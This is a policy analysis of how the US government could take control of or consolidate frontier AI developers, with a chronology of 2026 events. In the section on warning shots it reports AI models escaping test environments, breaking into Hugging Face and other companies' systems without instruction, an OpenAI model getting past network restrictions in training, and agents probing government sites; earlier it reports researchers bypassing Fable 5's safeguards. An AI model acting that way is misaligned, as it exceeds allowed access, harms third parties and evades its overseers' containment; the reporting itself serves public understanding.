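The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the president declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad and, within a day, freeze any property in which a foreigner has an interest or forbid dealings in it. On a broad reading, this covers OpenAI and Anthropic, which both have large foreign investors. A freeze could stop a company from trading, but it wouldn't make the government its owner. The act allows confiscation only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only of property belonging to foreigners who took part in the hostilities or attack. It also exempts "informational materials", and judges relied partly on that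 exemption when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok in 2020.

Secrecy orders are weaker still. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, defence agencies can have the patent office forbid an inventor to disclose an invention, for a year at a time. More than 5,000 orders are in force, but they apply to inventions in patent applications, and AI developers keep most of their training methods as trade secrets. Officials can also classify work that a company does for the government, but generally not research that the company funds itself. Neither power changes the number of developers, though secrecy might slow the spread of methods between them.

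### A new statute

The older laws don't authorise the government to transfer shares, merge companies, ban private frontier training or pay for any of this, but Congress could pass a law that does. The nearest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made the government the only legal owner of fissile material. Congress took about ten months to pass it, in peacetime and with a long argument over whether soldiers or civilians should be in charge. The DPA passed more quickly, becoming law 75 days after the Korean War began.

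Carrying out a law can take longer than passing it. In April 2024 Congress gave TikTok's Chinese owner 270 days to sell the app's American business or face a ban. The sale didn't close until January 2026, 21 months after the law passed, partly because Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement. A forced merger of AI developers could be delayed in the same way if the companies resisted and the president lost interest, although a war would probably prevent both.

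### What the courts would ask

Truman lost the 1952 steel case, *Youngstown*, because he had no statute behind him. Courts still use the test that Justice Robert Jackson set out in his separate opinion, which sorts presidential actions by what Congress has done:

| Congress has | The president's power | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| authorised the action | is at its strongest | a priority order for an existing model |
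| been silent | is uncertain, in a "zone of twilight" | posting federal monitors inside a company |
| opposed the action, openly or by implication | is "at its lowest ebb" | seizing a developer by decree |

Jackson put the steel seizure in the bottom row because Congress had passed other seizure laws and Truman had bypassed them, including the DPA's procedure, which his lawyers called "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". A president who seized an AI developer today would be in a similar or worse position, because Congress has since let that procedure expire. The president might argue that Congress has never considered AI and so has been silent. If judges accepted this, the outcome would depend heavily on how serious the emergency looked.

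A government can do a lot before it loses in court. Truman held the steel mills for 55 days. Trump used IEEPA to impose tariffs from February 2025 until February 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled that the act didn't allow them. The steel case ended sooner because the Supreme Court took it before the appeals court had decided it, and ruled within five weeks of the first judge's decision. The main tariff case went through an appeals court first and took almost nine months from the first ruling. A president who moved the country's chips to one project might have two months or a year before losing in court, depending on how quickly the Supreme Court took the case.

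Companies would also object on free speech grounds. Their argument is strongest when officials try to change what a model tells people, because courts have treated computer code and editorial choices about content as protected speech. Courts would probably strike down an order to retrain a model so that it praised the government, for example. The argument is weaker against an order about chips or ownership. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the TikTok law, accepting that Congress had acted on national security grounds and not to suppress particular views. Courts would probably also uphold a merger statute patterned on that law.

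### The price

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" for property it takes, which normally means the market price. The 5% stake that OpenAI discussed giving to a public fund was worth $42.6 billion, which values the company at about $852 billion in mid-2026. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by a former employee of a frontier developer who writes as jhallard, put the developers' valuations at about 25 times revenue early in 2026. At that multiple, Anthropic would be worth almost $1.2 trillion based on its annualised revenue of $47 billion, or about $700 billion at a more cautious 15 times.

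Buying both companies would cost between $1.6 trillion and $2 trillion, compared with a US defence budget of roughly $1 trillion a year. The Pentagon's entire 2027 request for DPA programmes, $30.4 billion, would buy less than 4% of OpenAI. Only Congress could provide the rest. It spent $2 trillion on pandemic relief in a single law, so the price would be more of an obstacle in calm times than in an emergency.

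Compensation needn't delay a takeover, because the government can take property first and let the owners sue for payment. The two sides would then argue for years about the company's value. If an export-control letter had already severely cut the company's sales, officials would want to pay the reduced value, while the owners would say that the letter was part of the taking and that its effect on the value shouldn't count.

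The government could avoid paying most of the compensation by taking the chips a developer uses instead of the developer itself. In 1917 it requisitioned a steel company's entire output for the following year, and a customer called Omnia lost a valuable contract to buy some of that steel. The Supreme Court ruled in 1923 that the government owed Omnia nothing because it had taken the steel, not the contract. An AI developer that rents its chips from a cloud company could also be owed nothing if the government took them. It would have a stronger claim if its lease gave it rights over particular machines. In 1931 the court awarded compensation to a paper mill that lost its water supply when the government requisitioned a power company's output, because the mill's right to the water counted as property.

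### Staff who can leave

No statute on this list can make a researcher do good work. The U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* excludes "contracts of employment" from the DPA's priority power, and the Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labour. Congress could draft AI researchers into the armed forces, but unwilling conscripts could easily run experiments that led nowhere.

Leaving is also unusually easy in this industry. California doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and jhallard notes that many leading researchers are already worth tens of millions of dollars, so they can afford to resign on principle. He expects the damage to begin before anyone resigns, as people stop working late and start writing memos to protect themselves. He then expects three or four important people to leave within a month, forcing their colleagues to reorganise. Much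 of what the departing researchers know isn't written down, partly because developers often don't understand why one training run succeeds and another disappoints.

His account is a thought experiment, and one of his examples is now out of date. Early in 2026 he cited Meta as proof that a company could hire star researchers at enormous salaries and still not return to the frontier. By September Meta ranked third among the world's developers. Money can apparently rebuild a frontier team, but Meta took more than a year to do it, and a government paying civil service salaries could hardly copy the method.

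The government also has leverage over researchers who resign, because they still need somewhere to work. A new American company would need tens of thousands of chips, and officials could use the DPA to make suppliers fill other orders first. Jhallard thinks that redirecting new chip orders would take months or years, but that the government could reassign existing data centres within weeks. The government could also slow power connections and permits. Cloud companies would have little reason to protect a developer, since many hold large government contracts and the DPA shields anyone who obeys an order from damages, even if a court later strikes the order down. The government also decides who gets a security clearance, and courts rarely review those decisions.

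These measures can keep former staff from building a rival in the United States, but they can't stop them from retiring, and they give foreign governments a good opening to recruit them. Clearances also have a drawback, since a classified project would shut out many foreign researchers. A president with enough legal power to take over every developer could still end up with the fastest chips but too few people who knew how to use them.

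### Hours, months and years

| Time to take effect | Power | Who must act | Could it reduce the number of developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours or days | Export-control letter | Commerce Department | Yes, by crippling one |
| Hours or days | Emergency economic order | President | Yes, by freezing one with foreign links |
| Weeks | Priority order | President or an agency he has authorised | No |
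| Weeks to months | Allocation of chips | President | Yes, if courts allow it |
| About two months or more | Voluntary agreement | President, attorney general and the companies | Yes, if the companies consent |
| Months | Secrecy order | Defence agencies and the patent office | No |
| Months to pass, perhaps years to carry out | New statute | Congress and president | Yes, by forced merger or state ownership |

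The legal powers that take effect within hours can stop a developer but can't combine it with another. A president might use them to speed up a combination, by threatening companies with export-control letters and offering them a voluntary agreement the next day. If the companies accepted, the law would allow a single joint project within two or three months. Their shareholders could still ask a court whether an agreement signed under that threat was voluntary.

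## How Washington reacted to capability jumps and military need in 2026

In the first half of 2026 the US government went to war with Iran, had a dispute with one of its main AI suppliers and learned of a sudden jump in AI's ability to hack. Writers on nationalization had named all three kinds of event as possible triggers for a takeover. Officials reacted within days or weeks, and once forced Anthropic to switch off its best models worldwide. They did not change the number of American frontier developers.

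### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic also held a top-secret clearance, granted after 18 months of vetting.

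The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon wanted Claude on a new internal platform and told the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a person involved. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that current models were too unreliable for such weapons. He also pointed out that agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A Pentagon spokesman, quoted by Common Dreams, answered that no company would dictate how the military makes operational decisions.

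The two bans existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon was using Claude. The military already had the model, so the dispute was about who had the right to set limits on it.

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, made the demand general policy on 9 January 2026, when he told officials to put "any lawful use" into every Pentagon AI contract. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the bans. Amodei refused on 26 February. He called the two threats contradictory, because Hegseth was treating Anthropic as a danger to national security and Claude as essential to it.

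Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at 3:47 pm on 27 February, before the deadline, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. Hegseth publicly declared the company a risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, including non-military work. He made a formal finding on 3 March. Three days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Claude, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

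Officials could have tried to compel Anthropic, but they dropped it as a supplier instead. Hegseth had told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. OpenAI signed a contract for classified work the day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Because a replacement was available so quickly, a Defense Production Act order would have gained the Pentagon little more than a change to one contract, and the government would have risked losing a test case over the law.

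The ban on contractors came closest to reducing the number of developers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold defence contracts and rent Anthropic much of its computing power. If they had obeyed Hegseth's order literally, Anthropic would have had too few chips to train a frontier model. But Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that all three were still offering Anthropic's models in June, and that investors had recently valued the company at $965 billion.

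The government had relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, with mixed results so far. In California, a district judge ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism. The government's only justification was a four-page memo, and its own lawyers no longer defended most of it. They conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model. The judge also considered it significant that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after the blacklisting and had told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close".

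An appeals court in Washington ruled two to one on 25 September that the Pentagon could exclude Claude from its own systems, including those its contractors run for it. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the request was still pending in November, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse). Morse expects the court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed its panels' pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). For now the narrow exclusion stands, but the district judge has found the wider ban illegal.

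That judgment came six months after the ban, whereas Truman had to return the steel mills after 55 days. A developer with less money or less loyal cloud suppliers might not have survived the wait.

### Why the war with Iran led to no merger

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. The war didn't cause the dispute, which had already been running for months, but officials who knew that fighting was close may have had less patience with a supplier's conditions.

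War has set off some of the fastest takeovers in American history. In 1917 the Navy controlled the country's commercial radio stations a day after Congress declared war. In 2026 the government didn't seize or merge any AI developer, even though the military confirmed using AI in the Iran conflict (Fox News, *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*).

One likely reason is that the war didn't create a shortage. Wilson took over the railways only when ships for Europe were waiting for coal that the companies couldn't deliver. The Pentagon had working models when the Iran war began, and the six-month phase-out let it keep using Claude while it brought in replacements. It objected to the terms of supply, but a merger wouldn't have changed them.

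A merger might even have weakened the Pentagon's position. Hegseth could drop Anthropic just before a war because other companies were willing to take its place. If the government had already merged the frontier developers into one project, and enough of the project's researchers had shared Amodei's objections, Hegseth would have had no other supplier.

Iran also has no frontier developer, so American officials had no reason to fear that it would build a better model during the war, or to pool chips and researchers to stay ahead. A war with China over Taiwan would put much more pressure on them to do so, since China is the main rival in AI and Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. The Iran war is good evidence that the US military can fight with commercial AI without taking over the companies, but it is weak evidence about what would happen in a war with China.

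The war helped the government in court. On 8 April the Washington appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude while the case continued. The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing the military's AI supply during active fighting. Courts might not show the same deference to a president who merged developers in wartime. Seizing a company, unlike choosing what to buy, is not a normal part of the Pentagon's job, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War.

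### From Mythos to an executive order

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release because of its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software. This capability jump came from a US company that the Pentagon had blacklisted weeks before.

The blacklisting didn't stop other parts of the government from working with Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, describes ten weeks of close work with the White House, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and national security agencies on a new policy, so the work began around 21 April. Mythos was also the main reason AI governance was on the agenda for Trump's mid-May summit in Beijing, according to The Cairo Review. The White House withdrew a first version of an executive order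 in late May, and Trump signed a slightly modified one, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The decision lag was therefore nine weeks at most.

The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to set up a system that works roughly like this:

1. The government measures a model's hacking ability with a classified set of tests.
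2. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether the model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Every step that involves a developer is voluntary, and the order expressly doesn't authorise a licensing requirement. The tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that could automate AI research might escape review unless it also had strong cyber capabilities. The government would usually see a model near the end of its development, after the developer had decided what to train and how. The order therefore mostly gives the government visibility into models, with some influence over who gets them first.

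Aschenbrenner had expected a frightening demonstration of this kind to push Washington towards a national project. It didn't, probably in part because an American company had the dangerous model and had already chosen to restrict it. Officials wanted to patch their own systems before someone else built an equivalent, so they needed early access and a list of flaws. The order also directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for companies and agencies to coordinate the patching. If a Chinese developer had announced Mythos, officials might have worried more about catching up.

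According to the Cairo Review article, Anthropic still weakened the case for private control. A company that withholds a model because it is too dangerous has accepted that the model isn't an ordinary product, so officials can reasonably ask why the company should be the one to decide. Officials forced the issue ten days after Trump signed the order.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic next released Fable 5, a public version of the restricted technology with strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to trusted partners.

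| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| By 12 June | Officials learn that Amazon researchers have found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives an export-control letter from the Commerce Department |
| 12 June, evening | Anthropic switches off both models for all customers |
| 26 June | The department lets approved organisations, and Anthropic's own foreign staff, use Mythos 5 again |
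| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The letter required a licence before any foreigner, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model in any country. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company didn't comply. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It couldn't check its users' nationalities in that time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

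Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, said officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which exposed minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could find too. Anthropic argued that holding every developer to this standard would stop nearly all new releases. But it also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with clear and fair procedures. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release.

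The administration gives a different account. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said the White House had first asked Amodei to fix or withdraw Fable 5 and he had declined, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Amazon's chief executive had reportedly called the treasury secretary about findings by the company's researchers. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision rested on the department's own assessment of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call".

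Anthropic later tested the bypass on eight other models, including some much weaker ones, and found that all of them could produce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. If that is right, the shutdown did little to stop attackers, who could have used a different model. The shutdown did lead Anthropic to train a new filter, which blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. Some of the government's evidence is still classified, so outsiders can't fully check either side's account.

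Some observers thought the administration was simply punishing Anthropic again. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, said he couldn't tell whether the motive was hostility to the company or an extreme concern for security. Two weeks later, officials also restricted the release of a model from OpenAI, a company they were on good terms with, which suggests that hostility wasn't the only motive. However, they sent OpenAI a request and gave Anthropic an order. If Sacks's account is accurate, this may be because Anthropic had already turned down a request.

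To get its models back, Anthropic promised earlier government access to new models and their safeguards, staff to work beside government testers, and a "significant" amount of computing power for government research. Lutnick kept the right to change the list of approved Mythos 5 users "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). In under three weeks, the government had moved from an offer of voluntary testing to a real say in who could use a frontier model, without buying a share or appointing a manager.

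The order may also have encouraged new developers abroad. Tom Tugendhat, a British MP, complained that dozens of hospitals and companies in Britain had lost access overnight, and French politicians called for more support for Mistral, the Paris AI company. Each ally that funds its own frontier model makes it harder for Washington to consolidate the field by merging American companies.

### Release reviews after June

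OpenAI planned to launch its GPT-5.6 model openly on 26 June. At the government's request, it released the model that day only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, 12 days later. OpenAI said such reviews weren't sustainable.

*The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by mid-July Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the lists of companies that got early access to their most capable models. The White House still called the arrangement voluntary. But when a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they didn't follow the route in the June order (S&P Global, 2026).

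Critics from different political camps call this licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on 26 June that the voluntary order had become a preapproval system in practice. Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress has made the same case there and in the legal journal Lawfare. He argues that no single step created a licence, but that a company that has watched the government shut down a competitor's product will treat a request as an instruction. The Fable 5 case supports him. However, the government let both companies release their models within three weeks, and a true licensing system would apply known conditions to everyone.

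The conditions are not public. Agencies reportedly finished the framework in early August, close to the deadline in the order, but the administration declined to publish it. It was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown, including which models the framework covers and whether a developer may share them with foreign governments. The reviews therefore rest on an unpublished agreement, backed by the threat of export controls. A future commerce secretary could tighten them with one letter or let them lapse.

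The secrecy matters for consolidation because officials could use the reviews to favour one company. If they cleared one developer's models in a week but held a rival's for six months each time, the rival would be selling obsolete products, since models lose their value within months, and might soon be unable to pay for its next training run. Conner worries about this sort of favouritism, though he gives no example of it happening. Favouritism would reduce the number of developers more slowly than a merger, but officials would never have to announce it.

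### Quick decisions and narrow control

| Case | Trigger | Decision lag | Time to take effect | What the government controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklisting of Anthropic | Hegseth's policy of 9 January | 7 weeks | Up to 6 months | Its own use of Claude |
| Executive Order 14409 | Mythos, April | 9 weeks at most | About 2 months | Early access, with the developer's consent |
| Fable 5 order | Release on 9 June | 3 days | Hours | Who could use two models |

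These decisions came quickly by historical standards. Washington took six months to decide on NASA after Sputnik, and the Mythos order took about a third of that. But NASA was a new agency with thousands of staff, whereas the order mostly told existing agencies to design a voluntary scheme. The Fable 5 decision was faster still because so few people had to agree. Kessler said that a letter of this kind doesn't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licences. Lutnick could also reverse the decision, and did so after 18 days. A merger would be much harder to reverse, so officials would have good reason to take longer than three days to decide.

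How long a takeover would take is still unknown, because in all of these cases the government controlled only purchases and releases, never a developer's staff, chips or training runs. Stopping a release took hours because Anthropic's own engineers did the work, under threat of prosecution, and only had to switch something off. Getting the same engineers to build a model for a state project would require much more of them.

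The next time a model alarms officials, they will probably decide what to do faster than they would have in January. They now have a classified test, daily contact with the leading companies and experience with a legal power that takes effect within hours. They also have less need for a takeover, since they can already stop a release.

In all three cases, officials objected either that a model was too dangerous to release widely or that its developer had put too many limits on military use. Having fewer companies train models wouldn't ease either problem. A government would have a stronger reason to merge developers if it thought American models weren't good enough, and nobody in Washington made that complaint about Mythos in the first half of 2026.

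## How Washington reacted to warning shots in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI models repeatedly escaped the environments where companies were testing them, and one group of models broke into another company's servers. Officials responded with private talks, a voluntary accord and a task force, all milder than the June order that made Anthropic switch off Fable 5. The five American frontier developers were still independent in December.

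### The incidents

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had tried to cut the tests off from the internet, but the models found a way out, took control of parts of OpenAI's research systems and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were looking for answers to the test. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible, but the models rarely gave up.

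OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot", which seems right. Nobody was hurt, and the models took only a limited amount of private data. But they had worked together for days inside another company's systems, and no person had told them to attack it.

Other developers had similar problems. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached real systems, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. Two of the affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. According to Virtualization Review's *OpenAI slows frontier AI training after Hugging Face breach* (2026), Anthropic found no evidence that its models were pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident, and Meta disclosed one too, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach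 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*.

On 20 September an OpenAI research model in a training run got past the company's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff received it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company then paused training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models. The pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

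This was OpenAI's second pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes an earlier two-week halt to some training and reports that the company's largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI slowed down because of the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be able to carry out extremely serious cyberattacks.

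Some of the summer's incidents involved the government's own websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents collected public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, a US financial regulator, and posted it elsewhere without being told to. Transluce, an outside evaluator, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack a Department of Education site. OpenAI hasn't confirmed that. Neither agency found that the agents had obtained nonpublic information or done any damage.

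Most of these details come from the companies themselves. The July break-in has had the closest outside scrutiny, because two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report. But Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still left some matters undisclosed.

### From private talks to an accord

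*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that two weeks after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in, the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures. Members of Congress criticized the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". In the same month, officials finished their unpublished framework for reviewing models before release. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that mainly large companies have seen it and that officials largely left open-source developers out. Small companies may find it harder to reach the frontier if they have to meet rules that only their bigger competitors have read, so the secrecy could unintentionally reduce the number of frontier developers slightly.

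By late September the White House was also asking OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British government testers until it had secured US systems, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

On 29 September Trump signed an accord with leaders of all five American frontier developers and of Nvidia. Each company promised four things:

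- strong internal controls
- internal monitoring of whether they work
- checks by an independent outside auditor
- a committee of its own board to read the auditors' reports

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The text says it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time.

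The accord gives officials very little control. The auditors report to company boards, so the government doesn't gain even visibility, the lowest rung of the ladder of control. Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, and other officials think this reporting can do as much as traditional oversight because it has consequences under securities law. Shareholders could presumably sue a director who ignored an auditor's warning. But securities law protects investors, and an accident could greatly harm other people while costing shareholders very little.

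It is hard to say how much the incidents influenced the accord. The accord came ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in and four days after the company announced the second pause, but also five weeks before midterm elections, when many voters were angry about data centres. Trump believed that fears about AI were overblown. A few days before the accord, he had agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers, but then told reporters that the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China.

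### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. The name comes from an order he signed the previous week telling federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists Kupor, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, among the other members. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

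These people disagree about what the government should do. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that Bessent and Wiles have quietly encouraged some oversight, including the release reviews, which now cover Google as well as Anthropic and OpenAI. David Sacks and Michael worry that regulation would slow the companies down or weaken competition. Neither side is known to want a merger, and anyone who wants to protect competition has a reason to oppose one.

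The task force has 120 days, which would end around 1 February 2027, so there is little to judge it by yet. Kupor suggested that it might recommend dividing AI regulation among several federal agencies, and said that fixed rules could quickly become obsolete. Dividing regulation would make a later takeover harder to organise, because no single agency would have the staff or authority to run one.

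One change since October has instead been towards centralisation. Staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre have begun reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). This could shorten the decision lag, since worrying test results would reach the president's advisers sooner. It could also make the results less reliable if testers felt pressure to find what the White House wanted.

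### A request to stop research

In early December The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

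The June order on Fable 5 restricted who could use a finished model, whereas this request concerned what the companies could research, which is more central to a developer's independence. If both companies had agreed, a government agency would have had a strong say over one field of their research. They would still have trained their own models and competed in everything else, so the arrangement would not have consolidated them.

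The National Security Agency has made a similar request before. Around 1980 it worried that university cryptographers would publish methods useful to foreign governments, and in 1981 an academic panel recommended that researchers voluntarily send it their papers before publication. The universities stayed independent. OpenAI and Anthropic have much more to offer the agency than those universities did, so it may push harder this time.

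### Do warning shots add up?

The warning shots of these months may be building up pressure that eventually leads the government to take control. Alternatively, companies and officials may be responding to each incident with a voluntary measure or a technical fix, so that little of that pressure carries over to the next.

*The Politics of Attention* (2005), by the political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner, describes a mechanism that would support the first reading. Officials can attend to only a few problems at once, and many people have to agree before a government changes course. So a government ignores a growing problem for years, falls badly behind, and then makes one large correction. Their evidence includes the US federal budget, where most yearly changes to a programme's funding are small, but very large ones are more common than a normal distribution would predict. For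 AI, the large correction could easily be a strict licensing law rather than a takeover.

The 2026 record is mixed on whether warning shots add up, that is, whether officials react more strongly to a later incident than to an equally serious early one. The September incident was less serious than the July one, yet Trump signed the accord and set up the task force within two weeks of it, while the July incident had led only to private talks. But the government became less coercive as the year went on. In June it threatened Anthropic with prosecution over a flaw in Fable 5 that had led to no known attack. In July OpenAI's models broke into another company, and the government issued no comparable order.

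This likely had several causes. OpenAI admitted fault and started fixing the problem, whereas Anthropic had reportedly declined to withdraw Fable 5. The model mainly responsible for the break-in wasn't on sale, so officials had no release to stop. A merger wouldn't have fixed the problem, because a state project with the same faulty test environment could have had the same accident. Officials would have had a better case for a merger if they had blamed the accident on racing between the companies.

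Overall, the second reading fits 2026 better. Contact between the companies and the government has grown with each incident, but the government's power to compel them has not. The absence of a takeover is still weak evidence about the future. At least eight incidents are described above. If each of eight incidents had an independent 10% chance of leading to a takeover, the chance of no takeover would be 43% (0.9⁸). If each had a 25% chance, it would still be about 10%. Officials also learned of several incidents together, so they had fewer than eight separate occasions to act.

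### What earlier disasters changed

Disasters lead to new policy less often than people expect. Thomas Birkland, who studied hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997), calls the kind most likely to change what a government works on "focusing events". These events are sudden and rare. They cause harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, and the harm is concentrated in a particular place or community. Officials and the public learn of them at about the same time.

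The Hugging Face break-in only weakly fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It was rare and revealed a larger danger, but it unfolded over weeks, did little visible harm and came to light in stages. A model that shut down a city's hospitals would meet every part of the definition.

Even a strong focusing event usually needs an existing proposal to produce a law. The oil tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Congress had been arguing about liability for oil spills since the 1970s, and it passed a law in August 1990, 17 months after the accident. The law made shippers pay more for spills and required safer tankers, but it did not merge or nationalize the oil companies.

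Within nine months of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the electricity companies had founded an institute to inspect one another's plants, an arrangement close to Trump's accord. Joseph Rees argues in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that it made the plants much safer, because every company knew that another accident anywhere could ruin them all. A federal regulator's power to punish plants that ignored the institute also helped. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump said the AI companies would be "policing each other". They may share the same interest in preventing accidents, but no regulator has the job of enforcing the accord. If a company ignored it, officials would have to improvise, perhaps with another export-control letter.

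Airport security shows how a government can respond to shocks with limited measures for years and then take over. A bomb destroyed an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988, killing 270 people, and Congress passed a modest security law two years later. After another airliner exploded near New York in 1996, and many people first suspected a bomb, Congress told the aviation regulator to certify the companies that screened passengers. The regulator still hadn't finished the certification rule on 11 September 2001, and Congress voted for a federal takeover of screening only after that day's attacks.

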